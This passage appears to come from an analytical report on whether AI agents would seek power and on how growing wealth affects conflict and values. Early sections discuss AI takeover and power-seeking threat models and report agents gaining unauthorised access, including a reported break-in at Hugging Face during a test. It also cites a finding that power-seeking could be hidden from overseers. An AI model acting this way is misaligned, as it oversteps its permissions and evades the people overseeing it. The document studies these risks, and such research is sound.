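Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people infer too much from these theorems. Power may help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that agents with those goals will pursue it, let alone that they will pursue it until they have permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

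He also objects to counting reward functions. Suppose engineers replace the switched-off state in the example with ten dream rooms, where the agent harmlessly counts sheep forever. The agent can now end up in twelve places, ten of them dream rooms. If all twelve rewards differ, a dream room has the highest reward in ten-twelfths of the ways to assign them, so "most" reward functions now favour leaving the real world. Either this prediction is sound and engineers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, presumably because a sensible agent would see that all the dream rooms are much the same.

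Thorstad adds that few agents could easily have had the reshuffled values. He rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one he could easily have had. He thinks the same applies to an AI system that can learn values and has had reasonably good training, even if far from perfect.

Much then depends on how well training works. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine itself a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that it could recognise the right answer, but not that it would act on that answer during a long task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mentions a 2023 finding that language models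 trained to maximise their reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. It also warns that punishing such behaviour may teach a system to seek power where nobody is looking.

Tests and incident reports from 2025 and 2026 include AI agents that gained access nobody had given them. In one incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident and judged in August 2026 that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. This fits the idea that agents seek access as a means to a narrow goal, but it doesn't show whether they would build up resources for general use, or do so outside tests.

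Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, accepts that some goals are convergent but denies that power is one of them. As Thorstad reports his argument, if we assume very little about an agent's desires, we can expect it to favour only keeping its options open, keeping its present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. An agent that wants to keep its options open might prefer not to disempower people, because doing so would leave it with fewer agents to interact with. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that agents would tend to keep their present goals, on the ground that an agent that abandons a goal has not thereby failed to take the means to it. If so, an agent might have less reason to gather resources to defend its goals, but it would still need resources to pursue whatever goals it had.

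Gallow also warns that some definitions make the thesis trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to avoid this by defining power without reference to what the agent wants. He defines a prospect as a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of prospects. He then asks what a random agent would choose. The agent maximises its expected utility, and its preferences are drawn from a lottery that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no pattern of preferences except complete indifference.

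| What the more powerful position offers | Chance that a random agent chooses it over the weaker one |
|---|---|
| Every prospect the weaker one offers, and others | More than half |
| Every prospect the weaker one offers, with room to shift the odds in any direction | Certain |
| Matching prospects about different outcomes, and others | At least half |
| Matching prospects about different outcomes, with room to shift the odds in any direction | More than half |

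The second row comes closest to Omohundro's claim about resources. If twenty coins let the Foresters do everything ten would, and also improve the odds of whatever they attempt, they will take the twenty, even if they must accept a small risk to get them. Tarsney says it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to see money or energy this way, since most real choices close off some possibilities as they open others.

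He also proves that no such measure can rank every pair of positions. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and doesn't mind the others prefers the first position, where it can be sure to avoid that outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/4 instead of 1/9. We therefore need to know something about the agent's values to say which position has more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour.

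The case that agents will seek power is strongest when they could gain nearly all of it. Someone who could bring about any outcome would be in the best possible position whatever she wanted, and being almost that powerful is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most expected-utility maximisers who have a good chance of getting it, unless they are already doing very well or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. His results support much weaker predictions where power is spread among many agents and seeking it is risky. That is the usual situation of people and states, so the thesis is best supported under conditions quite unlike those in which most conflicts have taken place.

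### Taking, making and buying

An agent that wants more power or resources doesn't have to take them from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that each could have any topping just by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous once agents want different things and won't give way. Similarly, the Pilgrims can get timber by growing it, finding it, buying it or raiding the Foresters' yard. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's Self-Aware Systems website, lists trade, theft and murder among the ways an advanced system might get what others own.

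Which method an agent uses depends on what each one would bring in and what it would cost. Suppose a Pilgrim worker can earn three coins a day in a quarry that nobody owns. On a raid he would bring home timber worth five coins, but weapons, injuries and revenge would cost three, leaving him two, so he does better in the quarry. If the quarry runs out and the best remaining work pays one coin, he does better by raiding. Raiding also becomes the better choice if the Pilgrims grow so much stronger than the Foresters that a raid costs only one coin, because he would then keep four.

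| | Work while the quarry lasts | Work after it runs out | Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups evenly matched | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pilgrims much stronger | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Evenly matched Pilgrims stay in the quarry while it lasts and are tempted to raid once it runs out. Much stronger Pilgrims are tempted to raid whether or not it has run out. Growth therefore makes raids less attractive when it opens a new quarry for everyone and more attractive when it arms one side, and a boom could easily do both.

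Buying the timber may be better still, because the worker who would have gone on the raid can earn a day's pay instead. Suppose the quarry has run out, so that a day's work pays one coin. If the Pilgrims buy the timber, they gain its value of five coins, less the price, plus the coin the worker earns. When the groups are evenly matched, a raid gains the Pilgrims only two coins, so buying is better for them at any price below four, and the Foresters would rather get something for their timber than nothing. When the Pilgrims are much stronger, a raid gains them four coins, so buying is better only at a price below two. The imbalance first lowers the price the Foresters can get, and it need not lead to a raid if both sides can rely on the bargain.

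In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades for as long as trading brings in more than force would. Some writers have argued that trade and cooperation are convergent goals too, so intelligent systems would have to behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this holds only while the machine is not much more powerful than the human race. Arbital gives the example of a machine that only wants paperclips. Trading with people might produce more paperclips than doing nothing, but the machine would trade only if it couldn't make even more by turning the people into machinery. *Down with the Old orthogonality thesis, up with the New* describes tournaments in which taking turns beat hoarding, but the players were alike, and a reader replied that hoarding would probably work well enough for a pharaoh.

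It is less clear whether plentiful resources elsewhere would protect the weak. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they would not be enough, because an agent could use the asteroid belt and strip the Earth as well. Showing that it would leave the Earth alone requires showing that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. They think this unlikely, since each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds about a hundred million joules in living matter. On these figures, the living matter holds only as much energy as about ten days of sunlight, so the land is the more lasting source of energy.

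But a cheap lunch in their model can use only resources that the agent's main plan leaves idle. If every Pilgrim is working in the quarry, nobody is free to raid the timber yard, so the Pilgrims will put off a raid that yields less than quarrying. How long they put it off depends on how fast they multiply. If their numbers double every generation, even a huge quarry will soon be full, and Pilgrims with linear values will then reconsider the raid. Pilgrims who want only a limited number of shrines may finish building before that happens.

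Unclaimed resources can also cause conflict. Self-Aware Systems predicts that advanced systems will explore space for resources and try to reach each region first, because the first to arrive has an advantage. If the Pilgrims and the Foresters both hear of a new quarry, each may spend coins on faster horses just to claim it before the other. The quarry holds the same amount of stone whoever wins, so the coins spent only on speed are wasted.

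## The case that growing resources reduce conflict

The two groups race to the new quarry because each expects to lose whatever the other reaches first. If the quarry were large enough, and both groups knew it, they might decide that racing was pointless. The engineer Eric Drexler made this kind of argument in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and revised it in a 2024 article of the same title. He doesn't expect anyone's values to change, and he accepts that dividing a given total is zero-sum, however large the total. But he argues that people who can see a vast expansion coming have much more to gain from securing a fair share than from fighting for a bigger one.

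### From ten coins to ten thousand

Drexler compares a fixed total with one that grows by half and one that grows a thousandfold. If the valley's treasury holds ten coins today, five for each group, the possible divisions look like this:

| Treasury | Equal split | One group takes 90 per cent | One group takes all the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 coins | 5 and 5 | 9 and 1 | no growth to take |
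| 15 coins | 7.5 and 7.5 | 13.5 and 1.5 | 10 and 5 |
| 10,000 coins | 5,000 and 5,000 | 9,000 and 1,000 | 9,995 and 5 |

With 15 coins, both groups can gain, but a group left with a tenth has only 1.5 coins, fewer than the five it started with. Drexler thinks the temptation to grab and the reason to resist are both still strong at this point. The turning point is a treasury of 50 coins, where a tenth equals the original five. With 10,000 coins, a tenth is 1,000, or 200 times what the group started with. The worst outcome for the weaker group is then that the other side takes all the growth.

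Drexler calls a future "Paretotopian" if a wide range of people today would strongly prefer it to the present. If resources grew a thousandfold, many ways of dividing them would meet this standard, so the parties would have less need to agree on exactly what is fair. Trying to take nearly everything also invites opposition, and perhaps a war that destroys the gains. In the talk, Drexler concludes that this risk makes the value of trying to grab everything negative, though he gives no figures.

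### Does a larger total lower the stakes?

Let the present treasury be one unit, so that each group starts with 0.5, and let the total grow to *K*. An equal split then gives each group 0.5*K*, and a successful grab gives one of them 0.9*K*. On the logarithmic curve that Drexler uses, the grab adds

ln(0.9*K*) − ln(0.5*K*) = ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59.

The *K* cancels out, so the extra share is worth as much in a treasury of 10,000 coins as in one of ten. Logarithmic utility alone therefore doesn't lower the stakes. The value of the fair share does grow with *K*. It is ln *K* better than the starting position, or 0.41 when *K* is 1.5 and 6.9 when *K* is 1,000. The gain from taking the extra share looks small next to 6.9, but a group that could have both without risk would still want both.

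Drexler concedes the point in the article's note about people who would rather double their present income than double an enormous windfall. He infers that how much people value a difference depends on their current position. To someone with five coins, 5,000 and 9,000 both look like enormous wealth.

A curve that bends more sharply than the logarithm would explain the same preference without any change of viewpoint. If utility is −1/*x*, for example, the grab adds

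1/(0.5*K*) − 1/(0.9*K*) ≈ 0.89/*K*,

which shrinks as the total grows. The square-root curve bends less sharply than the logarithm and gives the opposite result. These are the values of taking nine-tenths instead of half, and they are comparable only within a row:

| Utility | *K* = 1 | *K* = 1.5 | *K* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* | 0.24 | 0.30 | 7.6 |
| ln *x* | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| −1/*x* | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.0009 |

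All three curves have diminishing returns, but growing resources lower the stakes only if returns diminish faster than they do on the logarithmic curve.

Drexler's explanation and the sharper curve also lead to different predictions about what happens after the windfall arrives. On the −1/*x* curve, a group with 5,000 coins will never care much about getting 9,000. If the value depends on viewpoint, the group will eventually get used to having 5,000 coins, and the extra 4,000 may seem as tempting as four coins did at the start. An agreement that both sides were glad to make beforehand would then have to hold after they got used to being rich.

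### What a failed grab would cost

Lower stakes don't always make a fight less attractive, because losing may also do less harm. Suppose a group tries to grab nine-tenths and will end up with one-tenth if it fails. On the logarithmic curve, the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 27 per cent, and on the −1/*x* curve, if it is below 10 per cent. Neither threshold depends on *K*. With −1/*x*, this is because a richer valley reduces the gain from winning and the loss from losing in the same proportion.

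Growth does change the choice if fighting can destroy the growth itself. Suppose a grab has a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of ruining the expansion, which would put the group back at its original 0.5. Compared with an equal split, its net value on the logarithmic curve is

0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × ln *K*.

This is about +0.49 when *K* is 1.5, zero when *K* is near 200, and about −0.16 when *K* is 1,000. So Drexler's conclusion holds for a thousandfold expansion at this level of risk. The next table gives the highest risk of ruin at which the grab still pays:

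| Total | Logarithmic utility | Utility −1/*x* |
|---|---|---|
| *K* = 1.5 | 59% | 47% |
| *K* = 10 | 20% | 5% |
| *K* = 1,000 | 8% | 0.04% |

On the logarithmic curve, a group that is very confident of winning is hard to deter. If it puts the risk of ruin at 1 per cent, total resources would have to grow by a factor of about 10<sup>25</sup> before the grab stopped being worthwhile. On the −1/*x* curve, a factor of 45 would be enough.

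The result also depends on Drexler's condition that the parties face the expansion as a single decision. He puts ordinary world growth at about 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, an economy grows by half in about 12 years and a thousandfold in about 200 years, or about seventeen successive increases of a half. If the groups look only one step ahead, and a group whose grab fails loses only the latest step's growth, then the grab is worth +0.49 at every step. A thousandfold gain that could deter fighting when considered as a whole could therefore tempt the groups to fight at each step if it came gradually.

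### A galaxy each

Bostrom had already made a related argument about a much larger prize in *The strategic picture*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He considers projects racing to build a machine far more intelligent than people, which might open up the resources of space. If the observable universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one vacant galaxy for every person alive. Bostrom thinks most people would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a one-in-a-billion chance of owning a billion. Self-interest would then favour a deal that guarantees everyone a share, even a tiny one.

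Both offers give one galaxy on average, so any curve with diminishing returns favours the certain one. On the square-root curve, the lottery ticket is worth only about a thirty-thousandth as much as the certain galaxy. But a state with that curve that is leading the race might put its chances of winning at nine in ten, and it would then gamble. It would decline if one galaxy already gave it 99.9 per cent of what it could want, because winning could add only 0.1 per cent. Anything above about a one in a thousand chance of losing everything would outweigh that gain.

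Bostrom therefore says that his argument assumes preferences can be satiated. He thinks this is mostly true of ordinary selfish preferences but not of utilitarian ones. He also thinks growth could make selfish preferences harder to satiate. A billionaire today doesn't live a thousand times longer than a millionaire, so beyond a certain point more money buys only another house or a bigger boat. But if people could live as software, a thousand times the computing power might give them a thousand times as many years of experience, and perhaps greater mental ability.

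Even then, people might not become entirely insatiable. A life has to be lived in sequence, and physics limits how much computation can be done in sequence. Bostrom also expects most people to choose 2,000 extra years of life for certain over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, even though the gamble gives 3,000 years on average.

When total resources are very large, satisfying other people also takes a smaller share of them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) calculate in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that 5 per cent of world output would pay for a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone if the world economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings larger. They argue that the case for such a policy would then be much stronger than it is now, when it would take more from taxpayers and give less to everyone else.

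They argue that a little generosity matters more when a state is rich. It matters little whether a poor state gives foreigners 0.1 per cent of its income or nothing, since neither would achieve much. If a state were so rich that 0.1 per cent could give everyone in the world an excellent life, giving that much instead of nothing would make a huge difference, while giving 10 per cent might not add much more. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. Similarly, a planner who cares only slightly about animals might allow factory farming while meat is expensive to produce any other way, but would restrict it once society was rich enough. A planner who didn't care about animals at all would never restrict it.

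This works only for aims that others would allow if those aims used no resources. Pilgrims with 10,000 coins could buy the Foresters a wood elsewhere for a tiny part of their budget, but that would not settle the dispute over the hill.

A further difficulty arises if the richer side has linear values. Elsewhere in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a machine that would convert the whole accessible universe into hedonium. He suggests sparing the Milky Way, which would leave a hundred billion other galaxies to convert. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, shares Bostrom's preference for this compromise but objects that the other galaxies are irrelevant to the choice, because the same thing happens to them either way. The compromise might give up 10<sup>45</sup> very happy beings in the Milky Way for the sake of 10<sup>24</sup> others. Haggstrom suggests that excusing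 this loss as a small fraction of the total may be like excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive.

### What has to be true first

The argument that growing resources reduce conflict depends on four assumptions: the parties foresee the gain, each can expect a share, one side's wealth doesn't endanger the other, and fighting puts the gain at risk. If any one of these is false, the argument fails or at least becomes much weaker.

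In the talk, Drexler worried that serious policymakers would not discuss an expansion on this scale, even though he considered it physically realistic. He proposed that people outside government draft agreements in advance, so that these would be ready when events discredited the usual plans. Once everyone expected great abundance, he thought, fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd.

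Bostrom adds that contenders have reason to agree early, because while nobody knows who will win, each can treat a promise to share as insurance. A contender that pulls ahead has less and less reason to sign. So the parties have to take the prize seriously while they are still unsure who will get it. That period may be short, because the same breakthrough could convince everyone that the prize is real and show them who is about to win it.

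A larger prize can make a group more willing to fight if it expects no share of the growth. Suppose the Foresters believe the Pilgrims will take all the growth and leave them with their original five coins. They could attack first, with a 10 per cent chance of securing half the new total and a 90 per cent chance of losing half of what they have. On the logarithmic curve, compared with keeping their five coins, the attack is worth −0.58 if the treasury will grow by half, but +0.07 if it will grow a thousandfold. Bostrom describes the same danger in a race between two states: the one falling behind might attack in desperation, and the leader might strike first to prevent this. He thinks competitors would take fewer risks if each had a stake in the others' success.

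One participant in *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, doubted that a winner would share, predicting that everyone would support sharing until somebody gained an advantage. They saw hope only in projects so closely joined from the start that no party could cheat. Even a guaranteed share may not last if the number of claimants grows. Bostrom and colleagues warn that digital minds could copy themselves very quickly, which might push average income back towards subsistence. If their numbers doubled every year and each copy had an equal claim, a thousandfold gain would disappear in about ten years.

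### Status and security

Some people want to be richer than others, and more resources can't put everyone on top. Drexler answers that the present ranking could survive while absolute poverty disappeared. In his example, billionaires would build starships while the world's poorest would have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who want to keep their place, but it offers less to those who want to rise. Drexler claims only that abundance would reduce the problem "to some degree", and he says the desire for power over others would remain a difficulty.

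Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the desire for power also has diminishing returns in most people. They expect that a typical person would rather have certain control over her own life than a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives and a nine-in-ten chance of controlling none. If they are right, a guarantee of basic rights would satisfy most people. But people who compete to lead states or armies may be less likely to share this preference.

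Security is a harder problem, because a rival's wealth can endanger even people who don't care about rank. In the division that gives the Foresters a tenth of 10,000 coins, they are 200 times richer than before, but the Pilgrims have nine times as much as they do. If both groups spent everything on a fight, the Foresters would have one chance in ten of winning under the contest formula, the same as with one coin against nine, so growth has not made them any safer.

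Drexler thinks technology could solve this. At present, weapons that one side builds for defence often look threatening to the other, which arms in response. He argues that genuinely defensive systems would let both sides escape such arms races, and that stable defence is possible even when one side has far more resources. In the contest formula, for the Foresters to have a 90 per cent chance of holding out, each coin they spent on defence would have to count for 81 of the Pilgrims' coins.

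Growth would help more if safety had a fixed price. Suppose a wall that no army could break cost 50 coins. The Foresters could not afford it with one coin but easily could with a thousand. However, the Pilgrims could also spend their new wealth on better ways to break walls, so the Foresters would have to spend more to stay safe as the treasury grew. In his article, Drexler calls this issue central to a Paretotopian future but leaves a detailed treatment to other work.

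## Whether people's values move apart as they grow richer

In Drexler's argument, growth changes only what people stand to gain from sharing, but it may also change their values. In the best-known prediction of this kind, the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel expected people to care less about survival and more about self-expression as their lives became more secure. People who have lived through hunger or war tend to prize order, obedience and a close group that will protect them, while those who have always taken food and safety for granted have more room to care about choosing their own work, partner and beliefs, and about other people's freedom to do the same. Welzel calls values that put personal freedom first "emancipative". He thinks wealth and security encourage these values, which then lead people to demand a say in government.

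Inglehart also thought that people form most of their basic values before adulthood. If so, growth changes a society's values slowly, as generations that grew up secure replace generations that did not.

The thesis predicts which way values will move, but not whether they will move closer together. If every country grows rich and responds to wealth in the same way, poor countries will end up with the values rich countries hold today. But countries may respond differently. People who feel free to choose how to live may also choose very different lives, so a secure society could contain more variety than a poor one.

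Even countries on exactly the same path can move apart for decades if one sets out earlier. Suppose the share of people who accept divorce in year *t* is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*t* − *m*)/10</sup>),

where *m* is the year in which half of them accept it. This gives an S-shaped curve. If *m* is 40 in one country and 60 in the other, the gap between them widens and then closes:

| Year | Leading country | Following country | Gap in points |
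|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 2 |
| 20 | 12% | 2% | 10 |
| 50 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| 80 | 98% | 88% | 10 |
| 100 | 100% | 98% | 2 |

Surveys of both countries would show their values diverging between years 0 and 50 and converging between years 50 and 100.

### Seventy-six countries over four decades

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether national values have converged. They used the World Values Survey, which has interviewed representative samples of adults around the world since 1981. They analyzed responses from 406,185 people up to 2022, in the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice, to the 40 questions about values asked in all seven rounds. Some are about whether divorce or euthanasia can be justified, and others are about which qualities children should learn at home.

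They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the answers within each country. Their first measure, value variation, is the standard deviation of the country averages on one question, so it rises when countries spread out. Their second, value distinctiveness, is the typical distance between one country and the middle of the world:

*D<sub>i</sub>* = average over all questions *j* of |*m<sub>ij</sub>* − *M<sub>j</sub>*|.

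Here *m<sub>ij</sub>* is country *i*'s average on question *j*, and *M<sub>j</sub>* is the median of all the countries' averages. In one round, for example, Albania averaged 0.57 on the importance of teaching children hard work, and the median was 0.55, so a distance of 0.02 for this question went into Albania's average distance.

Variation between countries increased over time on 27 of the 40 questions. It increased most on questions that set individual freedom against obedience, rising by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. Countries did not diverge significantly faster or slower on questions that separated religious from secular outlooks.

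Jackson and Medvedev illustrate the pattern with Australia and Pakistan:

| | Australia, first survey | Australia, latest | Pakistan, first survey | Pakistan, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is an important quality in children | 39% | 18% | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The two countries moved in opposite directions on obedience. Both became more accepting of divorce, but Australia much more so. This second pattern is common. Acceptance of emancipative values rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas and stayed roughly level in Asia and Africa.

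Averaged over all 40 questions, a typical country's distance from the median grew only slightly, by about 0.003 per round, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the large changes come from a few questions about sex, family and death.

The survey added countries as it went on, and a more varied list of countries would produce divergence even if nobody changed their mind. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis on the 54 countries surveyed in at least three rounds, the 32 in at least four and the 18 in at least five, and found divergence each time. Among 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but did not move significantly further apart after that. Their other models suggest that divergence slowed gradually, which the S-shaped curves would also produce as the gap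 neared its widest point.

### Which countries moved away

Jackson and Medvedev compared five national characteristics that might explain why some countries have unusual values: income per person, inequality, globalisation, political rights and distance from the equator. Only income per person was a significant predictor, with richer countries having more unusual values. This pattern held in Europe, but they found no significant link in Asia or Africa, where they compared fewer countries.

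Countries with similar incomes have tended to hold similar values throughout the four decades. The standardised link between physical closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh. Countries with similar religions also have more similar values, after allowing for wealth and location. Jackson and Medvedev conclude that values are converging within regions while diverging across them. But the link with physical closeness would also have strengthened if regions had drawn apart while neighbouring countries stayed as different as before, so its rise is weaker evidence for convergence within regions than it looks.

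Political alliances may matter as much as wealth. In *Clashing Values*, Akaliyski and Welzel (2020) studied Europe between 1990 and 2014 and found that values diverged along the geopolitical divide that opened after the fall of communism, most clearly in emancipative values. Rivalry between blocs could push people's values apart, or different values could draw countries into different blocs, and either would produce the same pattern.

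Disagreement within countries matters too, since the people who have to share a budget are usually fellow citizens. Jackson and Medvedev measured how far individuals' answers fell from their own country's average and found no general trend, with citizens growing further apart in some countries and closer together in others. If growth reliably brought out hidden disagreement within countries, four decades of it should have produced a clearer trend toward divergence, at least on these 40 questions.

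They did find that countries whose citizens agree with one another tend to differ more from the rest of the world. Swedes and Norwegians largely agree in accepting divorce and abortion, while people in China and Ghana agree on different values. India and South Africa are more divided internally, and their averages are closer to the middle. Some of this may be arithmetic, since a country that splits evenly on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, while a nearly unanimous one must score close to 0 or 1.

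### Following later or going elsewhere

Jackson and Medvedev say that wealth may have caused the divergence. On their account, the West was only slightly more emancipative than other regions in the 1980s. Growing wealth then made Western countries more emancipative but had no such effect in most other places, so the gap widened.

Canada and Hong Kong both had an income per person of about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. Over those years, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both populations became more accepting, but the gap between them grew by half, from 0.20 to 0.30.

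The same doubling of income may change people's values more in Canada than in Hong Kong. If so, more growth will keep widening the gap until Canada reaches the end of the scale. Alternatively, Hong Kong may be changing in the same way as Canada but about 20 years later, since its score in 2020 was close to Canada's in 2000. In that case, the gap could close once Canada's score levels off. Hong Kong has already caught up on a different question. The share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in children rose from 19 to 52 per cent there, while it fell from 53 to 47 per cent in Canada.

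*World Value Drift*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, presents it as good that most of the world has not followed the rich West, since this preserves some variety. But its author suspects that elites everywhere are closer to the Western trend than the averages suggest, though he gives no figures for elites. He also says that other people tend to follow elites eventually. If he is right, the recent divergence is a stage on the way to convergence.

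The survey can't show whether growing richer moves people's values apart, because each round has different respondents and many other things changed along with incomes. Hong Kong, for instance, passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997. Jackson and Medvedev also mention migration, decolonisation and other political changes as possible causes, and say that more research is needed to establish what effect wealth has, if any.

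It is also unclear how much this divergence matters for conflict. An Australian who accepts divorce and a Pakistani who doesn't can each live under laws that suit them. Their aims are incompatible only if one tries to change the other's laws or they move to the same country. Emancipative values may even make it easier to share a country, because they include tolerance of people who live differently. Still, someone who cares a great deal about the freedom to divorce has more to lose from a government that forbids it.

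### What richer voters give weight to

Wealth could divide a society even if it left everyone's values unchanged. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, argue that voters treat their values as a luxury good, giving them more weight relative to material concerns as their incomes rise. They trace the general idea to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's 1943 "hierarchy of needs". They stress that the poor don't hold weaker or less extreme values, but have more urgent reasons to vote for their material interests.

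In a 2023 manuscript of the paper, Enke and colleagues describe a survey of 1,198 American voters. Respondents gave their opinions on five social issues, such as abortion and immigration, and five economic ones, such as health care and taxes on the rich. They then divided 100 points among the ten issues to show how much each would affect their choice of candidate. Voters with household incomes below $10,000 gave each social issue about 8.4 points on average. Those with incomes of at least $150,000 gave each about 1.1 points, or 13 per cent, more.

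Across the five social issues, this adds up to a rise from about 42 points to about 47.5, so even the richest voters gave more than half of their points to economic issues. Holding a view one step further from the middle of a five-step scale added about 3.5 points to an issue's weight, three times the effect of moving from the lowest income category to the highest. The link with income remained after Enke and colleagues controlled for each respondent's opinion on the issue, which suggests that the link reflects how much weight people give to their values rather than which values they hold. The sample came from an online platform and wasn't nationally representative.

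Their model writes a voter's utility as

*U* = [1 − *w*(*y*)] · *M* + *w*(*y*) · *P*.

*M* is how well a policy serves her material interests, *P* is how well it fits her values, and the weight *w* rises with her income *y*. Suppose three candidates are running in the valley. One offers a tax cut that scores 10 on material interests for everyone. The others offer shrines or a wild hill, which score 12 on values for the Pilgrims and the Foresters respectively. Nobody gets anything else from any of the candidates. If we borrow the survey's totals as rough weights, the choice looks like this:

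| Weight on values | Score of the tax cut | Score of the voter's own plan for the hill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.475 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

Pilgrims and Foresters all vote for the tax cut at the lower weight but split over the hill at the higher weight, although nobody has changed their mind about shrines. Forethought's formula for spending on needs and causes gives a similar result, but in that formula the share spent on the cause rises from zero to 99 per cent. The shift in this survey is far smaller and would change the votes only of people who were already nearly undecided.

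Diminishing returns might explain why the weight rises, but Enke and colleagues point out that they don't guarantee a rise, because tax policy also affects more dollars when a voter is rich. As with the stakes in Drexler's example, a tax cut would matter less to richer voters only if returns diminished faster than on the logarithmic curve.

Enke and colleagues also tested the idea on actual votes, using the American National Election Studies, with about 18,000 respondents from 1988 to 2020, and a separate survey of about 4,000 people that covered the 2016 election. In both, values predicted the votes of rich people better than those of poor people. Among the richest third of voters in the 2016 survey, strong moral conservatives were 60 percentage points more likely to vote Republican than strong moral liberals were, compared with 46 points among the poorest third.

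Enke and colleagues then looked at voters whose values and material interests pointed to different parties. Rich moral liberals were over 20 percentage points more likely to vote Democratic than poor moral conservatives were to vote Republican. This counts against the popular view that working-class Americans are especially likely to put culture before money. Poorer people's values could also look less important if their survey answers were noisier. That explanation is less likely because the researchers found no such difference between rich and poor in how well economic opinions predicted votes.

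These comparisons are all between richer and poorer people, so they don't show that a person's priorities shift when her income rises. The model does predict that if everyone's income grew by the same factor, poor moral conservatives would move towards the Republicans and rich moral liberals towards the Democrats. Both groups have done so over the past half-century. However, Enke and colleagues acknowledge that the poor moral conservatives did not get richer over this period, so growth can't fully explain why they moved. *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Polarization* (Enke, Polborn and Wu, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that richer supporters who care more about values pull the parties apart on social issues, and that poor voters then respond to the larger difference between the parties.

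### Growth and tolerance

The economist Benjamin Friedman expects growth to make such differences easier to live with. In his 2005 book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, he argued that growth more often than not encourages tolerance, fairness and support for democracy. He defined growth as "a rising standard of living for the clear majority of citizens" (quoted in Christianity Today's *Why Growth Is Good*, 2006), so a boom that enriches only a few people wouldn't count.

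Friedman's explanation starts from the fact that people judge their incomes by comparison. In *Economic Growth and the Moral Society*, he accepts that they soon get used to being richer, so a higher income brings little lasting happiness. But according to Davis and Knauss (2013), in *The moral consequences of economic growth*, he also thinks growth makes people care less about how they compare with one another. A family that lives better than it did ten years ago may worry less about whether the neighbours live better still.

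Friedman's argument is about the speed of growth, whereas Inglehart's is about the security that wealth brings. If a rich country's economy stopped growing but its people were still safe and well fed, Inglehart would expect them to stay tolerant, while Friedman would expect them to become less tolerant.

His evidence is mostly historical. According to Business Week (2007), he points to the Ku Klux Klan in the United States and the Nazis in Germany as examples of what can happen when growth disappears. He also blames stagnant middle-class incomes in the late twentieth century for rising intolerance in America. But he admits that the New Deal, the large public relief and reform programme of the 1930s, doesn't fit, since Americans adopted it during a depression. A reviewer for the *Journal of Markets & Morality*, writing in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2006), thought the book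 offered considerable evidence but did not find all of it convincing. If hard times in the 1930s could produce both the New Deal and Nazi rule, stagnation can't determine the outcome by itself.

Becchetti, Castriota and Rossetti (2007) found some statistical support in a survey of around 33,000 people in Germany between 1992 and 2004, in which those with higher real household incomes described themselves as more tolerant. This is closer to a test of Inglehart's thesis than of Friedman's, because it links tolerance to how much people have. The tolerance data are also self-reported.

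### Whether one group's gain is another's loss

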